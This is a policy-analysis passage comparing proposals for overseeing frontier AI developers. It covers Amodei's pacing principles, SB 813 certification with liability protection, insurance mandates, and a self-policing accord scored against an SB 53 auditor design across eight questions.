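Amodei (2026) wants to begin with law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most capable models. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models. The government could block a training run as well as a release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. The evaluators would work inside companies the way bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise.

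The outline contains several of the drafting clauses, including no protection from liability and evaluators who can see more than the company's summary. Its critics object for different reasons. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it doesn't go far enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which is about Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

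Anthropic has volunteered a much shorter wait than it would accept as law. Amodei proposes a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. Competition may explain the difference, since rivals don't have to wait at all. But a legislator who copied the voluntary practice would require less than a quarter of the wait that the company recommends.

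### Liability protection for verified developers

Other proposals rely on private checkers and reward developers for using them. Under early versions of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, state-approved private bodies would certify AI models, and their developers would gain protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Later bills of this kind call the checkers independent verification organisations. Supporters argue that private experts can update their standards faster than a legislature can, and that legal protection gives companies a reason to accept the checks.

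Such protection can remove the reason to take precautions that the certifier doesn't demand. Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million in injuries, and a $2 million precaution would cut the chance to 2%. Expected damages fall by $3 million, so the developer takes the precaution. If a certificate defeats half the claims, the saving falls to $1.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs. The certifier could insist on the precaution, but if several certifiers compete for the developer's business, one of them may not.

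Insurance uses private inspectors without removing liability. An insurer that must pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, ideally with one specialised insurer that the major developers jointly own. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but concedes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking.

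| Proposal | Who checks | Can the checks stop a release? | Protection for a company that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Industry-funded body with federal oversight | Not at first; later, yes | None stated |
| Amodei | Government or licensed testers | Yes, and a training run too | None |
| OpenAI's June proposal | Federal centre and private auditors | No | No "blanket" safe harbour |
| SB 813, early versions | Private bodies approved by the state | No, but a developer without a certificate loses the protection | A defence in injury lawsuits |

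Of the four, only SB 813 gives a company a reason to prefer the review to the duty. Amodei's outline adds the most to the law but needs approval from Congress and the president. Hassabis's body could start sooner, and would be the better choice if a statute set the date when its tests become compulsory.

### Two worked judgements

The eight questions for a sponsor have different answers for the September accord and for a design built on SB 53. In the SB 53 design, a developer adds to its framework a promise that an outside auditor will check its compliance every year and send the full report to California's attorney general. No law requires this promise, but the developer breaks state law if it ignores the promise while the promise remains in the framework. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

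| Question | September accord | SB 53 with an auditor who reports to the state | Where judges could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did similar layers work elsewhere? | Mixed: little sign of benefit from self-assessed Responsible Care, a modest gain from audited ISO 14001 | Mixed: Gujarat's old audits also reached the regulator, and many were false | Whether AI auditors fear for their reputations more than Gujarat's did |
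| 2. Does a law give it an effect? | Not directly, though a false public claim could be deceptive | Yes: a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the framework, and no safe harbour | Whether $1 million matters to a large developer |
| 3. Do companies keep such promises better under a law? | No law applies | Unclear after less than a year of SB 53 | How to read the unresolved disputes over OpenAI's models |
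| 4. Could it reduce or delay new law? | Probably somewhat, since most leading developers joined and it asks little | Less likely, because the duty already exists | Whether Congress could pass a strong bill in 2027 |
| 5. What followed earlier voluntary schemes? | State laws followed the 2023 White House commitments, but no federal law did | California made voluntary frameworks compulsory | Whether the voluntary schemes caused those laws |
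| 6. Can reviewers stop a release? | No | No | Little room to differ |
| 7. Would they report a fault? | Doubtful: the developer chooses, pays and receives the report | Somewhat likelier, because the state sees every report | Whether reporting helps when the developer chooses the auditor |
| 8. Do the terms protect the duty? | No: the text only says that making the steps law "may make sense" over time | Partly: SB 53 survives if the audit fails, but the developer can withdraw the promise | Whether public reasons for withdrawing would deter a company |

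Trump has promised a committee of about ten people to watch over the companies that signed the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord might do better on questions 6 and 7 if that committee gets access to audit reports and the power to act on them. As written, the accord adds almost nothing to any binding duty, and a regulator shouldn't reduce its own checks because of it. Whether it does harm depends mostly on question 4. Someone who thinks a strong federal law is achievable should regard the accord as a likely obstacle, but someone who expects the president to veto such a law until 2029 could reasonably prefer the accord to no federal arrangement.

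The second design strengthens the duty, but only slightly. The state gains reports that it can compare with the developer's public claims, and the developer gets no protection in return. The Gujarat comparison is a warning, because a developer that knows its report will reach a prosecutor has even more reason to hire a lenient auditor. A judge who gives that risk more weight could reject the design on the grounds that the reports would mislead the state. Letting the attorney general assign the auditor would answer most of this objection, and requiring 60 days' notice before withdrawal would make the promise harder to abandon. With both changes, I expect most judges would accept the design, even though no one in the scheme could stop a dangerous release.
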